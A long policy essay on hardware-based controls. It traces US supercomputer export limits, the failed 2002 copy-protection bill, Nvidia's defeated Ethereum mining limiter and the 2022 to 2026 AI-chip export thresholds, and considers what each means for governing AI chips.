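In the 1990s, American companies needed a government licence to sell their fastest computers to countries such as China. The government kept raising the limit as ordinary computers got faster, and in 2006 it changed the way it measured speed. A 2002 Senate bill would have required copy protection in almost every digital device, but it never reached a vote. Hardware firms lobbied on both the export limits and the bill and mostly got what they wanted, though rapid improvements in chips would have forced some of the changes anyway.

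### A speed limit for exported computers

Armed forces use fast computers to design weapons and break codes. US export rules therefore limited exports of computers according to their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter could calculate this figure from the machine's design. A higher figure meant more raw speed in principle. However, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that the figure didn't show how fast a machine would run a particular program.

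The MTOPS figure depended mainly on the processor's clock rate, the number of steps it takes per second. It left out how long the processor waited for data from memory and how well its parts were connected. In December 1997 a group of officials, company representatives and academics found that real machines' performance could differ from their MTOPS figures by a factor of two.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration divided countries into four tiers for computer exports, following an announcement by President Clinton the previous October. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, had no licence requirement. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. Countries in Tier 4, such as Iran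 and Iraq, could buy almost no fast computers.

| Date | New limits above which exports needed a licence, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | Tier 2: 10,000. Tier 3: 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | Tier 2: 20,000. Tier 3: lower limit raised to 6,500 from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | Tier 3: 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | Tier 2: 45,000. Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers |
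| January 2001 | Tier 2 merged into Tier 1. Tier 3: 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 |

The official reason for the increases was technical progress. The Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which put the August 2000 limits into effect, cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". Its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave much the same reason five months after the previous announcement.

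### Apple's personal supercomputer

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie gives the 450 MHz model a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, above the lowest Tier 3 limit of 2,000. If the rating was proportional to clock speed, the same processor would have passed the limit at about 324 MHz, so even the slowest G4, at 400 MHz, would have exceeded it. *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*, an article in Tom's Hardware, confirms that the restriction covered all three models.

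Steve Jobs, Apple's interim chief executive, told an audience in Paris that the G4 was officially a supercomputer and "we are prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide". *Apple Tries to Get G4 Export Ban Lifted* (HPCwire, 1999) reported that the company was asking the government to lift the restriction. David Moody, an Apple marketing director, doubted there would be a quick solution. In Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999), he said Apple would have to lobby Clinton, whose administration would then have to make its case to the Senate.

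"Prohibited" was probably too strong a word. Under the 1996 limits, a civilian buyer in China could get a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. But the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998 made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling a fast computer to a country of concern, and the sale needed a licence if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days. A company selling a few supercomputers a year could manage this, but it would have been very awkward for one selling thousands of desktop computers through shops.

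Apple also used the restriction in a television advertisement, which said the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon for the first time and called Pentium PCs "harmless". Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* notes that Clinton had raised the limit before the G4 went on sale, though the change didn't take effect until January 2000. Apple's campaign that autumn therefore can't have caused the increase that freed the G4 from the restriction. Pessimists Archive says computer companies had been lobbying for a change, so the industry as a whole may still have influenced it.

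### Many ordinary computers in place of one fast one

The limits applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could link many slower machines into a cluster. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Twenty PCs rated at 3,500 each would have a combined rating of 70,000, two and a half times the new limit for China, and none of them would need a licence.

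The GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that engineers had already built clusters of about that speed from ordinary parts. It includes photographs of clusters at Clemson University in South Carolina and at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. According to an analysis from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, a policy that ignored clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

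Adding up the ratings overstates a cluster's performance, because its computers exchange data over a network much slower than the connections inside a single machine. A cluster therefore works best on jobs that divide into nearly independent parts. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

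US agencies disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department thought they had made fast computers impossible to control effectively, while a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single large machine. The GAO's emphasis changed. In 2000 it used clusters to show that the limits didn't work, but in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) it objected that a higher limit would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build themselves.

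These positions are compatible because a weapons laboratory could get around the limit but would have to spend more effort on a less reliable computer. Current US export limits on AI chips also apply to each chip, though AI developers are far better at linking chips than the cluster builders of 2000 were.

### Who asked for the higher limits

The 1998 act required the President to justify each increase to Congress by reporting whether other countries could supply computers of the same speed, listing all the computers' potential military uses, and assessing the effect on national security. The GAO repeatedly found that the reports fell short. Its 1999 review found that the report for that year's increase implied more foreign competition than the evidence supported, because American companies and their partners dominated most of the market. In testimony the following year, the GAO added that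 the report called certain computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without clearly defining either term. The report for August 2000 covered only 22 of 172 known military uses.

Much of the evidence of technical progress came from the companies that wanted the limits raised. For example, the administration chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because the industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely sold by early 2001.

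The Register reported in March 2001 that some of George W. Bush's incoming officials were unimpressed by Clinton's explanation. But Bush himself more than doubled the limit in January 2002, and the GAO's investigation of that increase shows the industry's influence most clearly.

In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. Industry representatives told Defense officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. They also said that China was the most important long-term market and that foreign competitors would take it if the limit stayed the same. The President's report repeated the forecast about the servers and named ten companies that would make them.

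The GAO contacted all ten companies. By May 2002 only one, Unisys, was producing such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later or had no plans to, and some said there was little software or demand for a machine that powerful. Commerce hadn't formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally.

The forecast also didn't depend on much faster chips. Dividing 190,000 MTOPS by 32 gives about 5,900 per processor, slightly less than the 6,100 the industry had expected from a single chip in autumn 2000. The limit had risen almost sevenfold since then, mainly because the government now used a much larger machine as its benchmark.

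Export licences don't seem to have prevented many sales of computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or more. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export such computers and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. These figures leave out buyers who never placed an order because they expected delays.

Lobbying therefore seems to have brought the 2002 increase forward by at least a year. The earlier increases are harder to judge. By 1999 ordinary desktop computers were passing the lowest limit, and officials couldn't realistically have tracked every one. Even in early 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 overdue checks on how buyers in China were using American computers. Some increase was unavoidable, but the government relied on industry forecasts and made no independent estimate of how large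 the increase needed to be. The National Security Council, which helped coordinate the 2002 decision, declined to discuss it with the GAO.

### A new measure in 2006

By 2000 officials and companies considered MTOPS outdated, but the government kept using it for another six years. Commerce Secretary Donald Evans told the GAO in 2002 that Congress would have to change the law before his department could replace MTOPS.

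The United States also coordinated its limits with other exporters through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries at the time. In 2002, the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the other members to agree, while theirs stayed at 28,000. State Department officials worried that this would make later agreements harder to reach.

Wassenaar's members agreed on a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula gives performance in trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by type of processor. The Commerce Department wrote its guide to the calculation with a technical advisory committee that included industry representatives.

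The industry helped shape this change, but the technical case for it was strong even without lobbying. A new formula couldn't solve the problem of clusters, though. In 2000, the GAO had looked at three possible replacements for MTOPS and found that none would stop a buyer from linking computers that were each below the limit. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the GAO found that the White House's explanation of the change again fell short of what the 1998 act required.

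### A bill to put copy protection in every device

Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted more Americans to buy broadband. At a hearing on 28 February 2002, he said that 80% could get it but only 10 to 12% did. He blamed a lack of good films and programmes online, which studios held back for fear of piracy. On 21 March he and five other senators introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002).

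The bill worked in stages:

1. Device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have 12 months to agree on a standard security technology.
2. If they agreed on a suitable one, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would write it into regulations. If they didn't, the FCC would set a standard itself.
3. The regulations would take effect a year after publication, or roughly two and a half to three years after the bill became law.
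4. From then on, nobody could sell a new digital media device without the approved technology, and it would be illegal to remove it.

The copy-protection bill defined a digital media device as "any hardware or software" that copied copyrighted works in digital form, played them, or retrieved them for another device to play. A PC does all of these. Read literally, the definition could also include a PC's processor and memory chips, because they copy data constantly.

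In *S. 2048*, a conference slide, the law professor Pamela Samuelson warned that the bill would cover general-purpose computers and probably outlaw open-source media players, whose users can rewrite the code to remove the protection. Yet the bill required any software in the standard to be based on open-source code.

The bill still let viewers record television programmes at home for their own use. A copyright owner who used the technology to break the rules on permitted copying could owe $200 to $2,500 per violation.

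The bill didn't specify what circuits a chip would need, but the studios had suggested some. They worried about the "analog hole", in which someone plays a protected film, records the analogue output and turns it back into an unprotected digital file. One possible remedy was a watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the picture or sound that would survive this conversion. Regulations would require chips to detect the watermark and respond to it, for example by blocking copying.

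### Why the film and hardware industries split

The studios needed every device to follow the copy-protection standard, because one unprotected copy could spread around the world. Michael Eisner, the head of Disney, cited an estimate that people downloaded over 350,000 pirated films a day. In his testimony, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2002), he asked for the standard to be compulsory so that companies that ignored it couldn't gain an unfair advantage. He pointed out that Congress had already required UHF tuners in televisions and copy controls in video recorders.

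Computer makers sold machines that people valued partly for copying and editing files. InternetNews' *Senate Drops Digital Hammer* reported that the studios accused computer makers, and Intel in particular, of profiting from piracy. Hollings mentioned another possible motive, which was that some companies licensed their own copy-protection systems and would lose business if everyone had to use the same one.

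But the hardware firms had been working on copy protection with the studios since the mid-1990s, and their joint group had helped bring encrypted DVDs to market. By 2002 the two sides were deadlocked over broadcast television. Peter Chernin of News Corporation, which owned the Fox network, wanted a "broadcast flag", a marker for programmes that receivers must not pass on over the internet. The hardware companies that licensed the main system for protecting video sent between devices refused to add this to their licence. They said it might break competition law and put off other manufacturers.

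Leslie Vadasz, an executive vice president of Intel, told the committee that the company spent hundreds of millions of dollars designing a processor and billions on factories before selling any. He said Intel could work quickly only if it decided for itself what to put in its products, and that innovation "would come to a screeching halt" if the government joined in. In his written testimony, he called the idea of compulsory watermark circuits on chips "ludicrous".

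He also said that his industry was over 20 times as large as the media industry. He submitted figures of $600 billion for spending on information technology and $35 billion for the film industry's contribution to the US economy. These measure different things, and the first is only about 17 times the second.

Hollings called the warning of irreparable damage "nonsense" and reminded Vadasz that Intel had benefited from Sematech, a government-backed programme that had helped American chip makers with $900 million over ten years. Vadasz replied that giving an industry capital was different from putting regulators into its design process. His answer was weaker when Hollings argued that the rules for televisions and video recorders had worked well. Vadasz said that a video player does one narrow job while a computer does many, but he gave no evidence that a small added circuit would do the damage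 he predicted.

Vadasz made a better argument in a letter to the committee the same evening (2002). A computer cannot distinguish an unprotected film already on the internet from a home movie, so no chip or watermark detector could reliably stop people from copying the film. A chip that blocked all unmarked video would also block people's own recordings. Protection would work only for new films that studios released in protected form, and he said the technology for that already existed.

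### How the bill failed

Vadasz doesn't seem to have persuaded the committee. Mike Godwin, a lawyer who was in the room, wrote in *more on intel backs consumers in copyright war* (2002) that the senators weren't very receptive and came close to ordering the industry to do what Hollywood wanted.

The bill faced more serious opposition outside that committee. Hollings had acknowledged that copyright law was the Judiciary Committee's responsibility. That committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy (2002), had already objected to compulsory technology in a statement on 14 March, and he refused to support the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2002) opposed it the day after Hollings introduced it, complaining that manufacturers would need written approval from the FCC to improve their products.

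The *Congressional Record* index for 2002 lists nothing about the bill after the day it was introduced, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. Republicans then took control of the Senate, and John McCain replaced Hollings as committee chairman. McCain had said at the February hearing that he was wary of government technology mandates.

Political opposition stopped the copy-protection bill. Technical change can explain much of the rise in the export limits, but not the bill's failure, because Congress could have required the circuits even if pirates would have found ways around them. The hardware industry was a large part of the opposition, but Leahy had his own objections and consumer advocates worried about people's right to make copies. No committee vote shows which argument mattered most.

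Vadasz had accepted in his written testimony that the FCC might need to regulate digital television receivers. The studios got a narrower rule in 2003, when the FCC ordered manufacturers to make these receivers, including those built into PCs, obey the broadcast flag. A federal appeals court struck the order down in 2005, before it took effect, because Congress hadn't given the FCC the power to issue it.

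### Copy protection by contract

Hardware firms had already designed their own copy-protection system. Intel created High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to stop people from recording video as it travels over the cable from a computer or player to its screen. Digital Content Protection (2000), a wholly owned Intel subsidiary, published the first version two years before the Hollings bill.

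The system needs circuits in both the screen and the graphics hardware. Each device has a set of secret keys and a public number. When two devices connect, they exchange public numbers, and each uses the other's number to choose which of its own secret keys to combine. Genuine devices arrive at the same result and use it to encrypt the video. A player also checks a list of screens whose keys the licensing company has revoked, and won't send them protected video.

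Manufacturers agree to the rules by contract. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2023) requires products to follow its compliance rules, which the company can amend, and its robustness rules, which cover resistance to tampering. No law requires manufacturers to sign, but they have a strong commercial reason to, because a television without a licence can't show protected films at full quality.

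HDCP covers much less than the Hollings bill would have. It protects one connection, and a PC with HDCP can still copy ordinary files. Intel and its partners also kept control of the design, which the bill would have given to the FCC if negotiations failed.

The threat of legislation may still have helped to produce systems like HDCP. Vadasz told the Senate that Intel and the rest of the PC industry had organised the joint work on DVDs in the 1990s because studios were asking Congress for a compulsory system. Eisner thought the 2002 hearing had encouraged private talks. Intel also had a commercial reason to develop HDCP, since studios might not have released high-definition films for PCs without it. The public documents don't show how much each reason mattered.

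HDCP's security depended on one master secret, from which the licensing company calculated every device's keys. In September 2010 someone published that secret online. Intel tested it and confirmed to Fox News that the secret could produce working keys. After that, revoking a pirate's keys was of little use because the pirate could make new ones.

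## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that it would limit its next gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, to about half speed when mining Ethereum, one of the most valuable cryptocurrencies. No law required this limit, and Nvidia soon extended it to most of its new gaming cards. Nvidia removed the limit in October 2022. By then outsiders had defeated it and Ethereum no longer used mining.

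### How the limit worked

Ethereum's network paid its currency, ether, to people whose computers solved puzzles. Computers could solve these puzzles only by guessing, much like the hash puzzle that Monfared and colleagues sent to GPUs. Each guess needed data from scattered places in the graphics card's memory, so a card's hash rate, or guesses per second, depended mainly on the speed of its memory.

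Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver, the software through which a computer controls its GPU, would recognise this pattern and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Smith and Cutress (2021), journalists at the hardware site AnandTech, pointed out in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that if the driver alone enforced the limit, miners would have to alter only one driver to remove it from every RTX 3060.

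Bryan Del Rizzo, who ran public relations for Nvidia's GeForce cards, replied that the limit didn't rely on the driver alone but on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (TechPowerUp, 2021). Nvidia published few other details. The card checked Nvidia's digital signatures on the firmware and driver, so an owner couldn't simply install an altered version of either. The driver also checked for signs that the card was in a mining machine, such as a slow connection to the rest of the computer or no monitor.

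### Gamers, miners and used cards

Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, who were complaining that they couldn't buy any. Miners could earn about $15 a day with the top model, the RTX 3090, and some bought cards by the pallet directly from distributors.

The same announcement introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a separate product line for miners. These cards had no display outputs, so they were nearly useless for games. Even the fastest, the 90HX, was worse for mining than an RTX 3080 without the limit. It made 86 million guesses a second using 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 made 98 million using 224 watts. But at half speed, an RTX 3080 would make only 49 million. Limiting the gaming cards therefore made the mining cards much more attractive to miners, and Nvidia could charge a different price for them.

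Nvidia also had a reason to worry about used cards, because miners sold their gaming cards second-hand after an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, which hurt sales of new ones. Used CMP cards wouldn't compete with new gaming cards in this way, because gamers wouldn't buy them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, described Nvidia's part in that earlier boom in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022). The price of ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. Nvidia's senior managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply for gamers, so the company launched an earlier line of CMP cards, but many miners still bought gaming cards. The SEC found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors how much mining was adding to its gaming revenue, and Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

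The SEC also found that Nvidia couldn't track which gaming cards went to miners. Nvidia's staff had to estimate the effect of mining on sales from assumptions and salespeople's reports. A chip maker may know how many chips it has sold without knowing what buyers do with them.

### Fifteen months from launch to defeat

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit |
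| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a driver without the full limit |
| Mid-May 2021 | New RTX 3060 cards start to refuse older drivers |
| Late May 2021 | Limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti go on sale |
| August 2021 | Outside software restores up to 70% of the full mining speed |
| 7 May 2022 | The company NiceHash announces full speed on most limited cards |
| Later in May 2022 | The last two models reach 90% |
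| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limit |

The limit first failed when Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver that still contained code for internal use, which switched off the limit in some cases. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, as Smith explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because large mining companies mostly used Linux and some of the other checks still worked.

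Nvidia could fix the problem only in cards it hadn't yet sold. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), Smith reported that new cards would require a more recent driver. He thought Nvidia had probably blown one or two fuses in each new chip to make it reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware would reject older drivers. RTX 3060s from the first batches could keep using the faulty driver indefinitely. A similar mistake in an AI chip could matter for as long as the chip stayed useful.

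Nvidia then added the limit to three more models. According to Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, it labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so that buyers could tell them from earlier cards with the same name. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090, whose high price made it less attractive to miners. By early 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards Nvidia shipped from that generation had the limit.

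In August 2021 an update to the mining program NBMiner raised the mining speed of limited cards from 50% of normal to between 68% and 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Early in 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened to publish a way around the limit unless Nvidia met the group's demands, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The group doesn't seem to have published it before the police arrested its apparent members.

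NiceHash, which makes mining software, fully defeated the limit. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) dates the company's announcement to 7 May. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose rate rose from 77 million guesses a second to between 108 and 110 million. Two models with a newer version of the limit stayed restricted until later that month, according to Vortez's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*.

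The limit therefore lasted less than a month before Nvidia's mistake. On the LHR cards, it lasted less than three months before the partial defeat and just under a year before the full one. Even so, an LHR card bought in late May 2021 and always used with the best software available would have run at half speed until mid-August and at about 70% of full speed until the following May. It would have lost about a third of its possible output over that year.

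Ethereum then switched to a method of confirming transactions that didn't need mining. About a month later, Nvidia released a driver without the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes didn't mention the change, and it suspected that Nvidia wanted to clear its stock of unsold cards. PC Gamer thought this unlikely because few miners were left to buy them.

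A regulator who relied on a voluntary limit like this would have the same problem, because the chip maker could drop the limit once it no longer had a commercial reason to keep it, and might not tell anyone.

### Whether gamers got more cards

Halving the hash rate reduced a card's profit but didn't necessarily eliminate it. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day in profit. At that rate, a miner would recover the card's list price of $329 in about 66 days. If the limit halved the profit, this would take about 132 days. A miner might still accept that, and if the price of ether had doubled, the earnings would have returned to their original level.

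Several miners said the limit hadn't deterred them. One had bought nearly 30 RTX 3060s with the limit because more of them were available, and another used limited cards to mine a different currency that the limit didn't affect. NiceHash said the limit "did not discourage miners at all". These comments, collected in PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, are weak evidence. NiceHash's business depends on miners, and the interviews leave out anyone who decided not to buy the cards.

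Sales of the special mining cards don't settle the question either. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* puts them at $550 million for the year to January 2022, about 2% of the company's revenue. They fell from $105 million in the third quarter to $24 million in the fourth. Miners may have gone back to gaming cards after the limit was partly defeated in August, but changes in the price of ether could also explain the fall. Nvidia said it had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs.

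Card prices had already been falling for months when NiceHash announced a full bypass of the limit. Mining on an RTX 3080 Ti then earned about $3.50 a day, so the card would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself. Tom's Hardware therefore expected the bypass to have little effect on gamers.

### Why AI training would be harder to recognise

Ethereum mining was unusually easy for a driver to distinguish from games, and even from other computing, because it consisted almost entirely of random memory operations, according to *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* (Smith, 2021). Smith had not seen the limit slow down any other kind of program.

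Miners also couldn't disguise their work by changing the algorithm, because a miner who solved a different puzzle would earn no ether. A reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article pointed out that any change would split the currency in two unless the whole network adopted it.

An AI developer has much more freedom than a cryptocurrency miner to change the number format, batch size or order of the work and still get a useful result, in this case a model. Training and inference also share most of their operations, so a driver that slowed all large matrix multiplications would slow a chatbot as much as a training run. Classifiers can often distinguish training from inference by measuring power and memory use, but Rahman and Tajdari found disguises that caused them to misclassify the work.

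False alarms would also do more harm on an AI chip. Another reader compared the limit to antivirus software and expected it to cause little trouble only because few people used gaming cards for other heavy computing. Almost every job in a data centre is heavy computing, so a false alarm could halve the speed of a paying customer's work.

The mining limit is therefore a poor precedent for a chip that blocks training but allows inference. It is less relevant to licences that expire after a set number of operations, because a chip can count operations without identifying their purpose.

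### Who had the cards, and who could check them

Miners ranged from people with one card at home to companies with thousands, and nobody inspected the cards in their buildings. Anyone who got around the limit earned more money the same day and faced little risk of a penalty. Once NiceHash had done the difficult work of bypassing the limit, other owners only had to download a program. Nobody had to open a chip, so a tamper-proof case around the card would have made no difference.

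A large data centre is easier to check. An inspector can visit, ask which drivers the operator has installed and compare the answer with signed reports from the chips. A cloud company that used software like NiceHash's to bypass a limit would risk fines and the loss of its chip supply, and many employees would have to keep the secret. These risks could deter a company even if the technical limit were no stronger than Nvidia's.

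They wouldn't help with smuggled AI chips. Like the miners, the owners of those chips have the hardware, want its full performance and don't expect an inspection. They may also have far more money to spend on an attack than a miner who hopes to earn a few dollars a day from each card. If they share or sell the result, other smugglers won't have to repeat the work.

### Features that chip makers lock for money

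Chip makers already restrict their products when this lets them charge different prices for similar hardware. Intel, for example, allows overclocking (running a processor above its rated speed) on certain processors and locks most of its other desktop processors to prevent it. A reader commenting on Smith and Cutress's article noted that this rule is much easier to enforce than a limit on mining. A processor can measure its own speed, but has no easy way to detect what a program is for.

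Intel also charges customers to unlock built-in functions through Intel On Demand, which RAND's researchers compared to licences for AI chips. Those licences would use the same basic technique, but a regulator or treaty body would decide who gets permission.

The commercial version works partly because both sides gain from it. Intel can sell one design at several prices, and customers don't have to pay for functions they don't need. The owner of an AI chip gains nothing from a government's limit on it, unless accepting the limit is a condition for being allowed to buy the chip.

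Intel can also tolerate some cheating. If 5% of customers unlocked a function without paying, the company could still profit from the other 95%. The same rate of cheating might completely defeat a limit on AI training. If 5% of 100,000 Rubin GPUs escaped their limits, those 5,000 chips could together reach the EU's threshold in about 16 hours at their peak training rate.

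## Chips and memory designed around export limits, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to send their fastest AI chips to China. The rules define "fastest" with numerical limits, as the computer export rules of the 1990s did, and Nvidia has made several chips for Chinese customers that stay just below those limits. The government then changed its measures, moving from arithmetic speed and the links between chips to arithmetic speed per area of silicon, and later adding memory bandwidth.

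### A limit on arithmetic and links

The first rule was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It controlled a chip only if the chip met two thresholds. The chip's speed, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to reach 4,800. The chip also had to exchange at least 600 GB a second with other chips, counting both directions.

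Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Its NVLink interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB a second, so the Bureau seems to have based both thresholds on the A100.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so Nvidia had to lower only one. About a month after the rule, it introduced the A800, an A100 with NVLink cut to 400 GB a second. It then introduced the H800, an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 GB a second to 400. The Bureau counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs together, so the PCIe connection to the host also counted towards the limit and brought the H800's total to about 528 GB a second.

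The text covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher rate, so a limit that a buyer could undo with new software, like Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, would not have exempted a chip.

The slower link made training less efficient but still possible. Sending 10 GB to a neighbouring chip takes at least 22 ms on an H100 and 50 ms on an H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with 20 of each chip's 132 compute units (about 15%) set aside to manage communication. V3 was still one of the best openly available models when DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

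The 600 GB/s limit did not cover traffic between the processor and its memory, so Nvidia could keep using its fastest HBM. This mattered more after the next rule.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later the Bureau concluded that chips outside the first rule could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links, as the National Law Review noted, so slowing the interconnect no longer helped. The speed measure got the name total processing performance, or TPP, and a clearer definition:

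TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Data sheets already count this way, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it again. The 2022 rule used the bit length of the longest input or output of an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so the rule could be read as doubling their score. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

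The H100's data sheet gives 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. The rule uses the speed without it, about 989 trillion:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

A maker could avoid a limit on TPP alone by selling smaller chips. If it split the H100's design into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit, and a buyer could get the same total performance by ordering four times as many. The Bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers 814 mm², so its density is about 19. A quarter-sized version would have the same density and would still need a licence.

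For data-centre chips going to China, the two measures worked together like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Result under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, with refusal as the normal outcome |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, with refusal as the normal outcome |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter gives notice, and officials have 25 days to review it |
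| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter gives notice, and officials have 25 days to review it |
| Below these levels | | No licence needed under this rule |

In practice, the highest TPP that a maker could sell without notice was just under 2,400. Anything faster needed a density below 1.6, which means at least 1,500 mm² of silicon. Current factories can print a single die of up to about 860 mm². A maker could join several dies, but it would use a lot of expensive silicon for very little computing performance.

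Within weeks, reports appeared of three new Nvidia chips for China. Their reported speeds, with the die areas of the designs they came from, show how closely Nvidia followed the rule:

| Chip | TPP | Approximate die area | Performance density | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 × 16 = 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
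| L2 | 96.5 × 16 = 1,544 | 295 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Nvidia couldn't meet the density limit for the H20 with a small, cheap die. It instead used a die as large as the H100's, with less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic throughput.

### What the H20 kept

The H20 had more HBM than the H100 (96 GB compared with 80 GB) and a higher reported memory bandwidth (4.0 TB a second compared with 3.35). It also kept the full 900 GB a second of NVLink bandwidth, because the export limits no longer covered interconnect speed.

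Memory bandwidth matters most when a model writes an answer. To produce each token, the chip has to fetch all the weights of an ordinary model from HBM. If the weights take up 70 GB, the least time per token is:

- H100: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 21 ms
- H20: 70 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 17.5 ms

The H20 is therefore about 16% quicker here, although its TPP is 85% lower. Arithmetic speed hardly affects the result. At 8 bits per weight, a 70 GB model has 70 billion weights and needs about 140 billion operations per token. The H20 can do those in about 0.5 ms, so most of the time is spent reading from memory.

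This calculation is for one conversation at a time. A busy service groups requests and reads the weights once to produce a token for each, so a larger group needs more arithmetic but no more reads of the weights. With about 37 requests, the H20 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading the weights, and at about 44 it is no faster than the H100. The H100 can handle nearly 300 requests before arithmetic slows it down, and with groups that large it is more than six times as fast as the H20.

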